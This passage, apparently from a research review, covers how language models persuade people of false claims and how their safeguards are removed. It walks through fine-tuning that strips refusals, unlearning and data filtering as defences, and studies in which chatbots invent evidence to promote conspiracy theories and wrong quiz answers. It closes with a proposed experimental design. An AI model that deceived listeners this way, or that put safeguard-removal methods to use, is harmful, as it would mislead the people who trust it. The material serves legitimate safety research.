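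However, removing the usual safeguards may not make a model fully compliant. The Llama model that Dalmiere and colleagues used still refused to write persuasively after such editing. A model with truth-conditioned training might also argue badly for falsehoods without refusing, and removing refusals would not fix that.

Someone with suitable examples and access to the weights or a fine-tuning service can also fine-tune the model on arguments for false claims. Fine-tuning on conspiracy web pages, which are easy to find, was enough to make that Llama model comply. The examples may not have to be persuasive. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), models fine-tuned on severely incorrect medical answers had a deception rate of 34%, compared with 22% for models fine-tuned on ordinary medical data. But training on wrong mathematics did not make a model do worse on a test of disinformation.

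Removing safeguards mainly makes a model more likely to try to argue for falsehoods. Training it on examples that argue for false claims may make it more likely both to try and to succeed, because the training can also improve its arguments.

### Does truthful training add a barrier?

Truth-conditioned training could plausibly make a model harder to misuse. During training, the model is rewarded only when it argues for true claims, so when someone asks it to defend a false one, it may point out the error or argue for the truth instead. The signed reward could strengthen this habit, because it penalises persuading people of false claims. A user would then have to overcome the habit as well as any ordinary safeguards.

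The gated reward has no such penalty, so it does much less to discourage the model from arguing for falsehoods. Persuasion training might even make the model more likely to argue for harmful claims, as it did in *Emergent Persuasion*.

Even if a barrier does form, reversing a tendency probably takes much less training than building a skill. Refusing or complying is often a single decision at the start of a response, whereas arguing well involves many decisions throughout. Hackenburg and colleagues used tens of thousands of conversations for their reward modelling, while a small amount of fine-tuning nearly eliminated GPT-4o's refusals. Tendencies can be restored just as easily. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that fine-tuning on narrow sets of incorrect answers made models misbehave broadly, and that a small amount of harmless data could reverse the change. A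 developer could use such data to repair a model, but someone who wants to misuse the model would have no reason to.

Learning to persuade doesn't always take much training, though. The small Old Bailey prosecutors needed only 100 steps. Someone who wanted a similar model to argue for false claims could train it to do so directly, and would save little by starting from a truthful one. Starting from a truthful model would save more if its training had relied on conversations with real people or if the model were very large. No published experiment appears to have measured how much training it takes to reverse a habit of arguing only for the truth.

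### Whether training can remove a skill

A developer could try to remove the model's ability to argue for falsehoods instead of relying on it to refuse. *Machine unlearning* aims to remove a piece of knowledge or a skill from a trained model while leaving the rest intact. Researchers test whether the skill is gone by fine-tuning the model on the unwanted material and measuring how quickly the skill returns. If it returns much faster than a new model could learn it, the unlearning had only suppressed it.

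Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a model's weights can retain something useful for a skill that its outputs no longer show. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two gave nearly identical outputs, even on Korean text. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

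Next, the researchers trained a new network with random weights to imitate the English-only model's outputs. This copy was about as slow to learn Korean as the English-only model. The technique, called *distillation*, also made ordinary unlearning much harder to reverse. A version that needs less computation partly scrambles the old weights instead of starting again. It came close to the results of retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation.

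Keeping unwanted material out from the start can also work. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the data for *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of the missing material. Safeguards added after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred steps, and some in the experiment failed quickly even when the fine-tuning text was unrelated to biology.

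A newer method does more than leave the material out. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents from pretraining but periodically used some of them to push the model away from predicting medical text. They then counted how much medical fine-tuning a model with about a billion parameters needed to catch up with an unfiltered one:

| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
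| Filtering alone | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.15 million |
| Filtering, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

The last method required 20 times as much fine-tuning as filtering alone did, but its 2.09 million tokens are only about a ten-thousandth of the model's pretraining data.

None of this guarantees that an ability stays removed. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which a model contains none of the target information but recovers the ability in a single training step. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) adds that a developer should ask how easily a model could acquire an ability it never had.

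The ability to argue for falsehoods is harder to remove selectively than Korean or medicine because arguing for the truth requires much of the same skill. When Glarou and Jaggi suppressed medicine, the model also became worse at biology, though by much less. Arguments for true and false claims have far more in common than medicine and biology do. Removing the ability to order points well or answer a doubt would weaken both kinds of argument. Distillation would not separate them either, because a new network trained to imitate a model's truthful arguments would presumably learn whatever general skill made them persuasive.

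Filtering doesn't look much more promising. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it works for precise knowledge found in relatively few documents, but not for broad tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. General persuasive skill is probably more like those tendencies, since examples of argument are everywhere. Filtering could remove knowledge of particular conspiracy theories, but a user could put the missing details in the prompt. The biology models could use missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt.

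### Hosted and downloadable models

A model is much easier to change for someone who has access to its weights. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights and lets users send requests over the internet, so it can monitor conversations, block users, and repair or withdraw the model. But false persuasion would be difficult to filter, because an argument for a false claim can look much like one for a true claim unless the filter has a way to distinguish true claims from false ones. Users can also get around the safeguards through a fine-tuning service, as Kowal and colleagues showed with GPT-4o.

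Users can turn off any filters that come with a downloadable model. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. They argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can realistically aim only to make undoing them harder. Developers also can't recall the weights once they are released. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was too flattering, but it could not have withdrawn downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b.

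A model's size offers some protection against misuse. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document from Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, note that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise. They expect the risk of misuse to be concentrated in well-resourced groups. But they add that a group can share its modified model, so others may not have to repeat the fine-tuning.

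For a downloadable model, a cautious developer should therefore assume that someone will raise the attempt rate close to 100%, and test how well the model argues for falsehoods when it tries. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They found that it still performed worse than OpenAI's o3, a hosted model. A comparable test for persuasion would give the truthful model and the original the same fine-tuning on false claims, then compare how much each changes listeners' beliefs.

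## How persuasive models are when they argue the false side

Several research teams have asked existing chatbots to argue for false claims and measured how much people's beliefs changed. None of these models is known to have been trained with rewards for persuasion only when the claim was true. The studies therefore show how persuasive models already are when arguing for true and false claims, but not whether such training would make them better at arguing for false ones. How dangerous any such improvement would be depends partly on how persuasive the models already are.

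### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared the true and false sides most directly. An earlier version, with three of the four studies, appeared in January 2026 as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.

American participants each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who rated its truth between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). A language model then argued for or against the theory, with the side randomly chosen, and participants could send it up to ten messages. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true, so a model arguing for a theory was almost always arguing the false side.

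The first three studies had 2,724 participants and used OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first, the model was a copy fine-tuned to remove nearly all its safeguards. The second used the standard model. In both, the instructions allowed the model to lie and invent evidence. The third used the standard model again but told it to rely only on accurate arguments. The average changes in belief, in points, were:

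| Version of GPT-4o | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |

In the first two studies, the model was about as good at promoting the theories as at debunking them. Neither study found a clear *truth advantage*, which is how much more the same persuader moves listeners toward true claims than toward false ones. Given the margins of error, the average truth advantage could still be as large as about 1 point in the first study and 3.6 points in the second. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations.

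One participant in the second study was 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o endorsed the theory and invented evidence for it, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. A second conversation, in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims, brought it down to 10%.

Although the average effects were similar, debunking produced more very large shifts. In the first study, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The researchers suggest that the truth may have an advantage in changing minds in lasting or consequential ways, but say this needs more research. The scale may explain part of the gap, because the average starting belief was 55 and more people probably had room to fall 40 points than to rise 40.

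People also preferred the model that misled them. They rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking model), said it gave them more new information, and found it less adversarial. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading one. They may have preferred the misleading model because they had chosen theories they found partly believable, so it agreed with them while the debunking model had to contradict them. Users' ratings would therefore be a poor way to detect a model that spreads falsehoods.

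Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then learned that the AI had misled them, and had a second conversation that corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first study and 15.4 in the second, ending 5.8 and 3.2 points below its level before the first conversation. The false beliefs were not hard to correct in these studies, but people misled outside an experiment would rarely get an immediate correction from a system that had read the whole conversation.

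The studies had no group that skipped the persuasive conversation. Costello and colleagues instead relied on earlier experiments in which people who talked to an AI about something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs. If beliefs drifted slightly on their own, one side would look a little more persuasive and the other a little less, but this could not produce shifts of 12 points in both directions.

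### Telling the model to use only accurate arguments

A second model with web access fact-checked the conversations. Each contained about 12 or 13 checkable claims that bore on the theory. The fact-checker rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted ratings below 40 as false. The shares of false claims were:

| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
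|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The model without safeguards made a fair number of false claims even when debunking, which fits the earlier point that a persuader may also invent evidence for a true conclusion. When the standard model argued for a theory, the accuracy instruction reduced its false claims by about three quarters, so GPT-4o could evidently identify and omit many of the false claims it would otherwise have made.

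The instruction also made the model much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, while debunking worked almost as well as before. But the 4.6-point average includes conversations in which the model didn't try to persuade people of the theory. The January version of the paper separates these out, using slightly different estimates (its average rise is 4.83 points). The automated judge from the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation found a real attempt in 85.4% of conversations. In the rest, the model often began by promoting the theory, then argued against it as it set out the facts. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points, about as much as deliberate debunking did.

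If x is the average rise in the conversations where the model did try, then:

0.854x − 0.146 × 14.4 = 4.83

This makes x about 8.1 points, which is about 68% of the standard model's 11.9 points and 60% of the 13.6 points for the model without safeguards. The January version reported reductions of 67% and 58% for these conversations, but those percentages must be the shares that remained. The revised version calls them shares retained and puts them at 64% and 57%. So when the model tried to persuade, the accuracy instruction reduced its persuasive effect by only about a third compared with the standard model.

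The rest of the fall in the average came from the model giving up or changing sides, which lowered it from 8.1 points to 4.8. The earlier fall from 11.9 to 8.1, a little over half of the total, came from the model being less persuasive within the rules even when it tried. This split is rough. The model probably gave up most often on the theories with the least true evidence behind them, so 8.1 points may overstate how well it would have done if it had argued for all of them.

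To make the comparison fairer, the researchers generated replies for both sides of each theory and kept only the theories the model was willing to argue both ways. On those, promoting the theory moved people 3.2 points less than debunking it, with an uncertainty range of 0.2 to 6.1 points. The truth therefore had a modest advantage once GPT-4o was required to be accurate.

The instruction was part of the prompt, so anyone who controlled the prompt could leave it out and restore the model's 12-point persuasive effect. The instruction would protect people mainly when the company running the chatbot wrote it and users couldn't override it.

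### Misleading people with true statements

Costello and colleagues think the remaining 8 points came largely from paltering. A model that can't invent evidence can still pick out suspicious-looking facts, leave out the context that explains them, or put two true statements side by side so that the listener draws a false conclusion.

The most accurate conversations support this. The researchers sorted the conversations in which the model promoted a theory by the average accuracy of the model's claims. In the most accurate quarter, belief still rose by 13.4 points without safeguards, 9.7 with the standard model and 8.2 under the accuracy instruction. However, the researchers did not assign accuracy at random, and a theory with more truth in it would produce both more accurate claims and more belief. The model also averaged a little under one false claim per conversation under the instruction,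 so paltering may not account for the whole effect.

Skill at finding real evidence should carry over at least a little to false claims, because true facts can be used to mislead (paltering). Under the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o moved people about 70% as far when promoting a theory as when debunking one (8.1 points compared with 11.2 in the January version). This compares how persuasive the model was on each side, not how much training improved it. Still, it suggests that skill with real evidence could help the false side more than one might guess, at least where there are plenty of suspicious facts to choose from. Conspiracy theories may be close to the worst case because people build them largely by collecting such facts, whereas a false answer to a physics question has far fewer true facts in its favour.

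Models that are free to lie seem to rarely mislead people without also making false statements. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, whose instructions also allowed lying, models defending false answers made false statements in 94% of conversations and misleading ones in 68%. Only 51 of the 3,563 conversations with model and human persuaders contained misleading statements without any false ones. The true number could be higher, because people checking the transcripts agreed less often about what was misleading than about anything else they looked for. If careful readers can't agree on what counts as misleading, a reward that penalised it would be hard to apply consistently.

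### Newer models

The fourth study in the revised paper used newer models than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. It tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2, and brought the total number of participants to 3,996. When the instructions allowed lying, Costello and colleagues still found that the models, taken together, were not consistently more persuasive when arguing for the truth. GPT-5.2, unlike the others, almost always refused to promote the conspiracy theories. GPT-5.1 had seldom refused to do so in the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, so either GPT-5.2 was more likely to refuse in general or it refused because it was asked to lie to a real person.

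These refusals show that a developer can release a strong model that won't argue for conspiracy theories when given an ordinary prompt, which the GPT-4o results might have led readers to doubt. Nobody in the study tried to get around the refusals.

The fourth study also asked participants to write mock social-media posts. Debunking a theory had a large positive effect on the posts, while promoting one had little effect, so people the model had misled generally did not spread what it had told them. The harm from a persuasive model may therefore spread less than the change in private belief suggests, although mock posts written for researchers are only a rough guide to what people share with their friends.

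### Quiz answers with money at stake

People may be less careful when judging a conspiracy theory than when a mistake would cost them money. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. The first study had 1,242 participants. Some took the quiz alone, while others could chat with a persuader, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant whom the researchers paid for success. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to steer the quiz taker toward the right or wrong answer. The questions covered trivia, common illusions and forecasts.

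A follow-up study tested DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, with a separate group taking the quiz alone. It replaced the forecasts with questions on finance and conspiracy theories. The shares of correct answers were:

| Persuader | Quiz takers alone | Steered toward the right answer | Steered toward the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid participants | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
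| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Both models lowered accuracy more when misleading people than they raised it when helping. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points and lowered it by 15.1, while DeepSeek raised it by 8.3 and lowered it by 17.5. The human persuaders moved it by 7.8 points in either direction.

But deceptive persuaders had more answers they could change, because people taking the quiz alone already got about 70% right, leaving truthful persuaders only the other 30% to improve. Liu, Salvi and colleagues note that this may partly explain the larger effects of deception. One way to adjust for it is to divide each effect by the share of answers that could have changed. Assuming that persuasion never backfired, Claude corrected 41% of the answers that would have been wrong (12.2 of every 29.8) and caused errors in 22% of those that would have been right (15.1 of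 every 70.2). The figures for DeepSeek are 34% and 23%, and for the human persuaders 26% and 11%.

By this measure, all three persuaders were better at talking people out of wrong answers than right ones. The same data can therefore show an advantage for falsehood if one counts points gained, or for truth if one counts the share of minds changed. Points gained are better for estimating how much damage a deceptive model would do to a group of people, while the share of minds changed is better for judging how well the model argues.

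Claude also became less persuasive as the quiz went on. It started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders in how often quiz takers chose the answer it wanted, and lost about 1 point with each further question. Almost all the decline came when it argued for wrong answers, where it lost 1.6 points per question. People who had stayed at least 80% sure of a right answer while Claude argued against it went along with Claude less often afterwards, 60.5% of the time compared with 72.6%. DeepSeek showed a similar pattern. A model that often misleads the same person may become less able to persuade them, though after ten questions Claude was still ahead of the humans or close to level with them.

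### When listeners already know the answer

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* helps explain when the truth has an advantage. Its four experiments used 30 two-choice questions, half on physics and the rest on probability, logic and general facts. Participants first answered the questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with a persuader, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The persuader was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

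The researchers also varied how often the persuader had been right in earlier conversations, which makes many comparisons of true and false claims hard to interpret. The last conversation in the first and fourth experiments avoids this problem, because the persuader's record did not determine whether it was now arguing for a right answer or a wrong one. The persuader always disagreed with the participant. The table gives the share of participants who ended up with the persuader's answer:

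| Persuader | Average confidence beforehand | When the persuader was right | When the persuader was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, first experiment | 21% | 76% | 82% |
| GPT-5, fourth experiment | 90% | 78% | 63% |
| Other participants, fourth experiment | 90% | 65% | 33% |

With participants who had little confidence in their answers, GPT-4.5 was about as persuasive when arguing for wrong answers as for right ones. The 6-point difference in favour of wrong answers could easily be chance. With confident participants, persuaders did better when arguing for right answers. The advantage was 32 points for humans, clearly more than chance would produce, and 15 points for GPT-5, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The advantage looks smaller for the model than for people, but that difference was not significant either.

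To get a better estimate, the researchers combined 677 conversations with models from all four experiments, using only first and last conversations. They estimated a truth advantage of about 1 point for people who had been 50% confident in their answer and 17 points for people who had been 90% confident. The larger advantage came almost entirely from people who had been confident and right. Among people who had been right, the model's estimated chance of changing their minds fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence. Among people who had been wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%.

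Even so, in the third experiment GPT-4.5 changed the minds of 42% of participants when it argued against an answer they had got right with 95% confidence on average. Participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. People who ask a chatbot a question usually aren't sure of the answer, so the situation in which the truth showed little or no advantage is probably more common.

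The truth advantage also seems to depend on conversation. Some participants in the third experiment got a message that stated which answer was correct, with no argument. When they were not told afterwards whether they had been right, they accepted 25% of the true messages that contradicted them and 32% of the false ones. In conversation, the corresponding figures were 81% for right answers and 48% for wrong ones. The conversation figures come from the earlier discussions, in which each persuader was either always right or always wrong, so they are weaker evidence than the last conversations. But they suggest that people needed to hear the argument for a wrong answer to see what was wrong with it, rather than simply finding the true answers more plausible.

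### When the model gives up

Some of the truth advantage came from models that stopped defending the false answer. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The right answer is day 9. GPT-4.5, told to argue for day 5, conceded in 54% of those conversations, because simple doubling shows that day 5 is wrong. Across all the questions, the models conceded in 8.0% of conversations on the false side and in one of 1,467 on the true side. When they conceded, their success against people who disagreed dropped from 71% to 8%.

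The combined set of 677 conversations included only 12 concessions. Excluding them slightly reduced the overall truth advantage, to just below statistical significance, but did not weaken the link between the advantage and the listener's confidence. Excluding them may also overcorrect, because a model might concede when a listener has found a flaw that no argument could repair. That concession would result from the claim being false, not from a lapse in effort.

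GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. This may be partly because the fourth experiment dropped the questions that had caused the most trouble, including the sourdough one. But GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of its false-side conversations on the remaining questions, so GPT-5 may also follow instructions more closely. If newer models are better at sticking to an assigned position, the part of the truth advantage that depends on models conceding will shrink even if their arguments don't improve.

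As in the debates on subjective questions, the persuader's own view complicates the comparison, because GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would mostly have given the right answers if asked neutrally. Human persuaders sometimes believed the wrong answer, so their results can separate the effect of believing an answer from the effect of its being right. When they defended an answer they had rejected in the initial quiz, they succeeded 74% of the time if it was right and 26% if it was wrong. When they defended their own answer, the gap was smaller, at 56% and 43%. People seem to find it hard to argue for something they believe is false. These experiments can't show whether models have the same difficulty.

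### Why the studies disagree

Differences in what listeners already knew account for much of the apparent conflict among the three groups of studies. GPT-4o was as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them, the quiz persuaders changed wrong answers more easily than right ones, and GPT-5 was more persuasive when arguing for the truth, an advantage GPT-4.5 mostly lacked. Everyone in the conspiracy studies was unsure of the theory, much like the participants with little confidence in the first physics and logic experiment, and in both cases the two sides did about equally well. In the quiz, people could answer 70% of the questions correctly on their own. Presumably, many of those who would have been right knew the answer and many who would have been wrong were guessing, which would make the right answers harder to change.

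A model's persuasiveness on the false side also depends on the kind of claim. During a conversation, a listener can work through how a sourdough starter doubles, and a false answer will eventually contradict itself. The listener would have to look things up to test a claim about a secret government programme. This fits the earlier argument that false claims lose the most persuasive force when the listener can check them. It might also explain why the accuracy instruction had such a large effect on conspiracy theories, because it removed invented evidence that the listener could not detect.

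The studies also used different models, released between 2024 and 2026. It's hard to say how much that mattered, because no experiment here tested several models with the same questions and listeners while holding their willingness to argue equal. The quiz also paid people for correct answers, and the other studies didn't. That may be one reason quiz takers grew warier of a misleading model. In the physics and logic experiments, people who received no feedback kept trusting a model that had been wrong four times in a row as much as one that had always been right.

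### Stronger persuaders and weaker ones

Although none of these studies trained a model, some of them compare a stronger persuader with a weaker one on both sides. That is as close as they come to the question of carry-over. If being more persuasive mainly meant being better at presenting the truth, the stronger persuader's lead should be larger on the true side. The opposite happened. The table shows how much more often each model succeeded than human persuaders did:

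| Model | Lead over people, true side | Lead over people, false side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.5 points | 10.3 points |
| DeepSeek v3 | 2.1 points, not significant | 6.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 13 points | 30 points |

Part of this pattern is a ceiling effect. In the quiz, people followed the human persuaders' advice on right answers at least 85% of the time, which left the models little room to do better. Comparing odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) partly corrects for this. Claude's odds of success were about 1.4 times those of the human persuaders on right answers and 1.5 times on wrong ones, so most of the difference between right and wrong answers disappears. For GPT-5 the ratios were 1.9 and 3.5, but with so few conversations the gap between them could be chance. The comparison for DeepSeek is weaker than the others because it uses human persuaders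 from the earlier study.

Claude's confident wording may partly explain why it was more persuasive. It used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more than the human persuaders did, and this statistically accounted for about 1.5 points of its 7.6-point overall lead. A confident tone works whether or not the claim is true. But it can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek used these words even more than Claude and was less persuasive overall. Claude also wrote more, about 70 words per question compared with 14 for the humans. The extra length seemed to help, but its effect was unclear once the researchers accounted for other features of the wording.

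This agrees with the result for lone advocates in the reading-comprehension experiments, where selecting more persuasive arguments helped wrong answers more than right ones. But the models' lead over human persuaders may not come from persuasion training. People may do badly on the false side because they dislike lying or can't think of a plausible argument for something they know is wrong, and a model may have neither problem even before such training. Rewarding it for true claims would then improve different skills from the ones that put it ahead of people.

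The high starting levels also limit how much training could add for some listeners. GPT-4.5 already persuaded 82% of unconfident participants to accept a wrong answer, so training on true claims could raise that by at most 18 points. There is much more room for an increase among people who are confident in a correct answer, and with conspiracy theories, where GPT-4o raised average belief by 12 to 14 points out of a possible 45 or so.

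## How to measure the carry-over from true claims to false ones

Existing persuaders differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to isolate the effect of truthful training, so a direct test needs copies of one model that differ only in their training. The test described here is a proposal that combines methods from published experiments.

### Four copies of one model

The researchers would start with a single model and make four copies of it:

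- The *untrained copy* gets no further training.
- The *truth-trained copy* gets a truth-conditioned persuasion reward and argues only for true claims during training.
- The *outcome-trained copy* gets an outcome-only reward and argues for true and false claims equally often.
- The *unrelated copy* gets the same amount of reinforcement learning on a task that involves no persuasion.

Each copy then argues for both answers to a set of two-choice questions, like those in the quiz and physics experiments. Every question has one true answer and one false answer on the same subject. The test questions should not appear in training, or the truth-trained copy could do well on the true side by repeating arguments it had practised.

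Wei and colleagues have released code for their outcome-only training, which researchers could adapt for both persuasion copies. Their Old Bailey trials wouldn't be suitable, because a jury's verdict doesn't establish whether the defendant was guilty.

Suppose the four copies moved listeners by these invented amounts, in points on a 100-point scale:

| Copy | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
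| Untrained | 10 | 8 |
| Unrelated | 11 | 9 |
| Truth-trained | 15 | 11 |
| Outcome-trained | 15 | 13 |

Measured against the untrained copy, the truth-trained copy gained 5 points on true claims and 3 on false ones, which suggests a carry-over of 0.6. The unrelated copy also gained a point on each, without practising persuasion. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at staying on topic or following a required format, and both would help it argue for anything. Wei and colleagues' reward, for example, included a bonus for correct formatting. Subtracting the unrelated copy's gains leaves 4 points on true claims and 2 on false ones, so the carry-over is 0.5. Without the unrelated copy, persuasion training that taught nothing about persuasion could raise both scores by a point and appear to have a carry-over of 1.

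The unrelated task should resemble the persuasion training in everything but persuasion. For example, the copy could interview a simulated partner to fill in a form, which would work if the number of turns and the formatting bonus were the same. Training on mathematics would be a worse choice because it could improve the copy's arguments about physics and probability.

The outcome-trained copy shows how much a model gains from practising false claims directly. In the example, it gained 4 points on false claims over the unrelated copy, while the truth-trained copy gained 2. Both gained 4 points on true claims, so rewarding only true claims halved the gain on false claims without reducing the gain on true ones. If one copy had learned more about persuasion overall, the researchers could compare versions saved at different stages of training, choosing two that were equally good at arguing for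 true claims.

Giving the copies equal training takes more than running the same number of steps. A gated reward is always zero on false claims, so a truth-trained copy that saw both kinds of claim would learn nothing from half its conversations. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem when they rewarded a persuader only at the end of each conversation. In a growing share of cases, every attempt at the same scenario had the same outcome, so the algorithm had nothing to reinforce. Adding a reward for each turn raised the rate of full acceptance from 36% to 52.5%. Details of the reward unrelated to truth can therefore have a large effect, so they need to be the same for both persuasion copies.

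### Refusal, ability and speed of learning

The researchers would test each copy on false claims in three conditions: as a company would deploy it, with an explicit instruction to argue for the assigned answer, and after a small, fixed amount of training on false claims. The first condition measures what an ordinary user would encounter. The other two make the researchers less likely to conclude that a copy can't argue persuasively for false claims when it is only refusing to.

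GPT-5.2's results in the conspiracy experiments show how easy that mistake would be to make. When Costello and colleagues told it to promote conspiracy theories, it tried to do so in only 21% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in about 16%. Participants' belief in the theories fell by 14 points on average, but that is almost no evidence of how persuasive GPT-5.2 would be if it tried to promote them. A truth-trained copy might behave the same way.

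The researchers should therefore record attempts, refusals, concessions and arguments for the opposite side separately. Costello and colleagues judged attempts from the model's first substantive reply, so a model that began to argue and later conceded still counted as making an attempt. A copy that often refuses might argue only for the most plausible false claims, so the fairest comparison would use only the claims that all four copies argued for.

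For the third condition, each copy would get the same small number of training steps with a reward for persuading listeners of false claims. The aim is to overcome reluctance without teaching much new skill. Nobody knows the right number of steps in advance, so the researchers could test the copies after 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. Long training could hide an initial difference. Wei and colleagues' two prosecutors, for example, started at different levels but both finished close to the maximum.

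Testing at several points would also show whether the truth-trained copy learns to argue for falsehoods faster. Suppose the unrelated copy starts at 9 points on false claims, reaches 11 after 20 steps and 13 after 40, while the truth-trained copy starts at 11 and reaches 13 after 10 steps. The truth-trained copy has a head start worth 20 steps, and it also gains the next 2 points in half as many steps. Someone who wanted to misuse the model would benefit from both. This comparison would also include a sneaky prover that started from helpful training alone, which the prover-verifier game lacked.

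### How many people the test needs

The first conspiracy study gives a rough idea of how much belief changes vary from person to person. The 13.6-point average rise in belief when the model argued for a theory had a 95% confidence interval from 12.2 to 15.1. Costello and colleagues divided 1,092 participants about equally between the two sides, so this group had about 546 people. Half the width of the interval is 1.45 points, which implies a standard deviation of:

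√546 × 1.45 / 1.96 ≈ 17 points

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 17² / d²

An n of about 1,130 is enough to detect a 2-point difference, such as the truth-trained copy's lead over the unrelated copy on false claims in the example (11 points against 9).

Testing whether the carry-over is below 1 takes more people. The test compares the 4-point gain on true claims with the 2-point gain on false ones, and each gain is a difference between two groups. The result therefore includes random variation from four groups instead of two, so each group must be twice as large. Detecting the 2-point difference takes about 2,270 people per group, or about 9,100 in total. Even then, the estimated carry-over of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.8.

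These figures assume equal group sizes, one conversation per person, and an analysis that adjusts for starting beliefs, as Costello and colleagues' did. They also assume the same standard deviation in every group, which wasn't true in the conspiracy study. When the model argued against a theory, the interval was wider, from 10.1 to 14.1, which implies a standard deviation of about 24 points. If the true-side groups in the new test varied that much, each of the four groups would need about 3,400 people.

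The real effect could also be smaller. In the political persuasion experiments, reward modelling made the small open models only 2.32 points more persuasive. If half of a gain that size carried over, the difference between the two sides would be about 1.2 points, and detecting it would take about 6,700 people per group. The study would need fewer participants if each discussed several questions, but a false argument in one conversation could make someone more suspicious in the next. Everyone who heard false arguments would also need a correction afterwards.

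More participants can't make up for too few questions or training runs. A copy might do unusually well on one set of 30 questions, so the test needs many more than that. Training the same model twice can also produce somewhat different persuaders, so the researchers should train several versions of each copy. With only one version of each, they could measure the four models precisely and still not know whether the type of reward caused the differences between them.

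### Simulated listeners

Testing all four copies on both sides in all three conditions would take about 54,000 people at 2,270 per group, and more if the training is repeated. Model listeners are therefore an attractive alternative, provided they respond to arguments roughly as people do.

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, compared 391 people in the United Kingdom with simulations of the same people. Participants gave their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs before and after reading three Reddit comments on each topic. Six language models predicted each person's final view. Five of the six showed no clear average bias when they were given the person's starting view, but all six were biased when they had to guess it from demographic and personality information.

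Simulated listeners in the four-copy test should therefore start with beliefs taken from real people. Even then, they might not find the same arguments persuasive as people do. The models changed their views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and their rankings of how convincing the comments were barely correlated with the participants' rankings. People disagreed widely about the comments, so no single ranking could have matched them all. But the test has to detect which copy argues better, and a listener persuaded by different arguments than people are could pick the wrong copy.

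Using several model listeners helps less than one might expect. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, eight models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people. A persuader that works on listeners from three developers, as Liu and colleagues' did, may therefore work because of something that models share and people don't. The mismatch with people was about as large for factual claims as for claims about values or policy, so limiting the test to questions with known answers wouldn't remove it.

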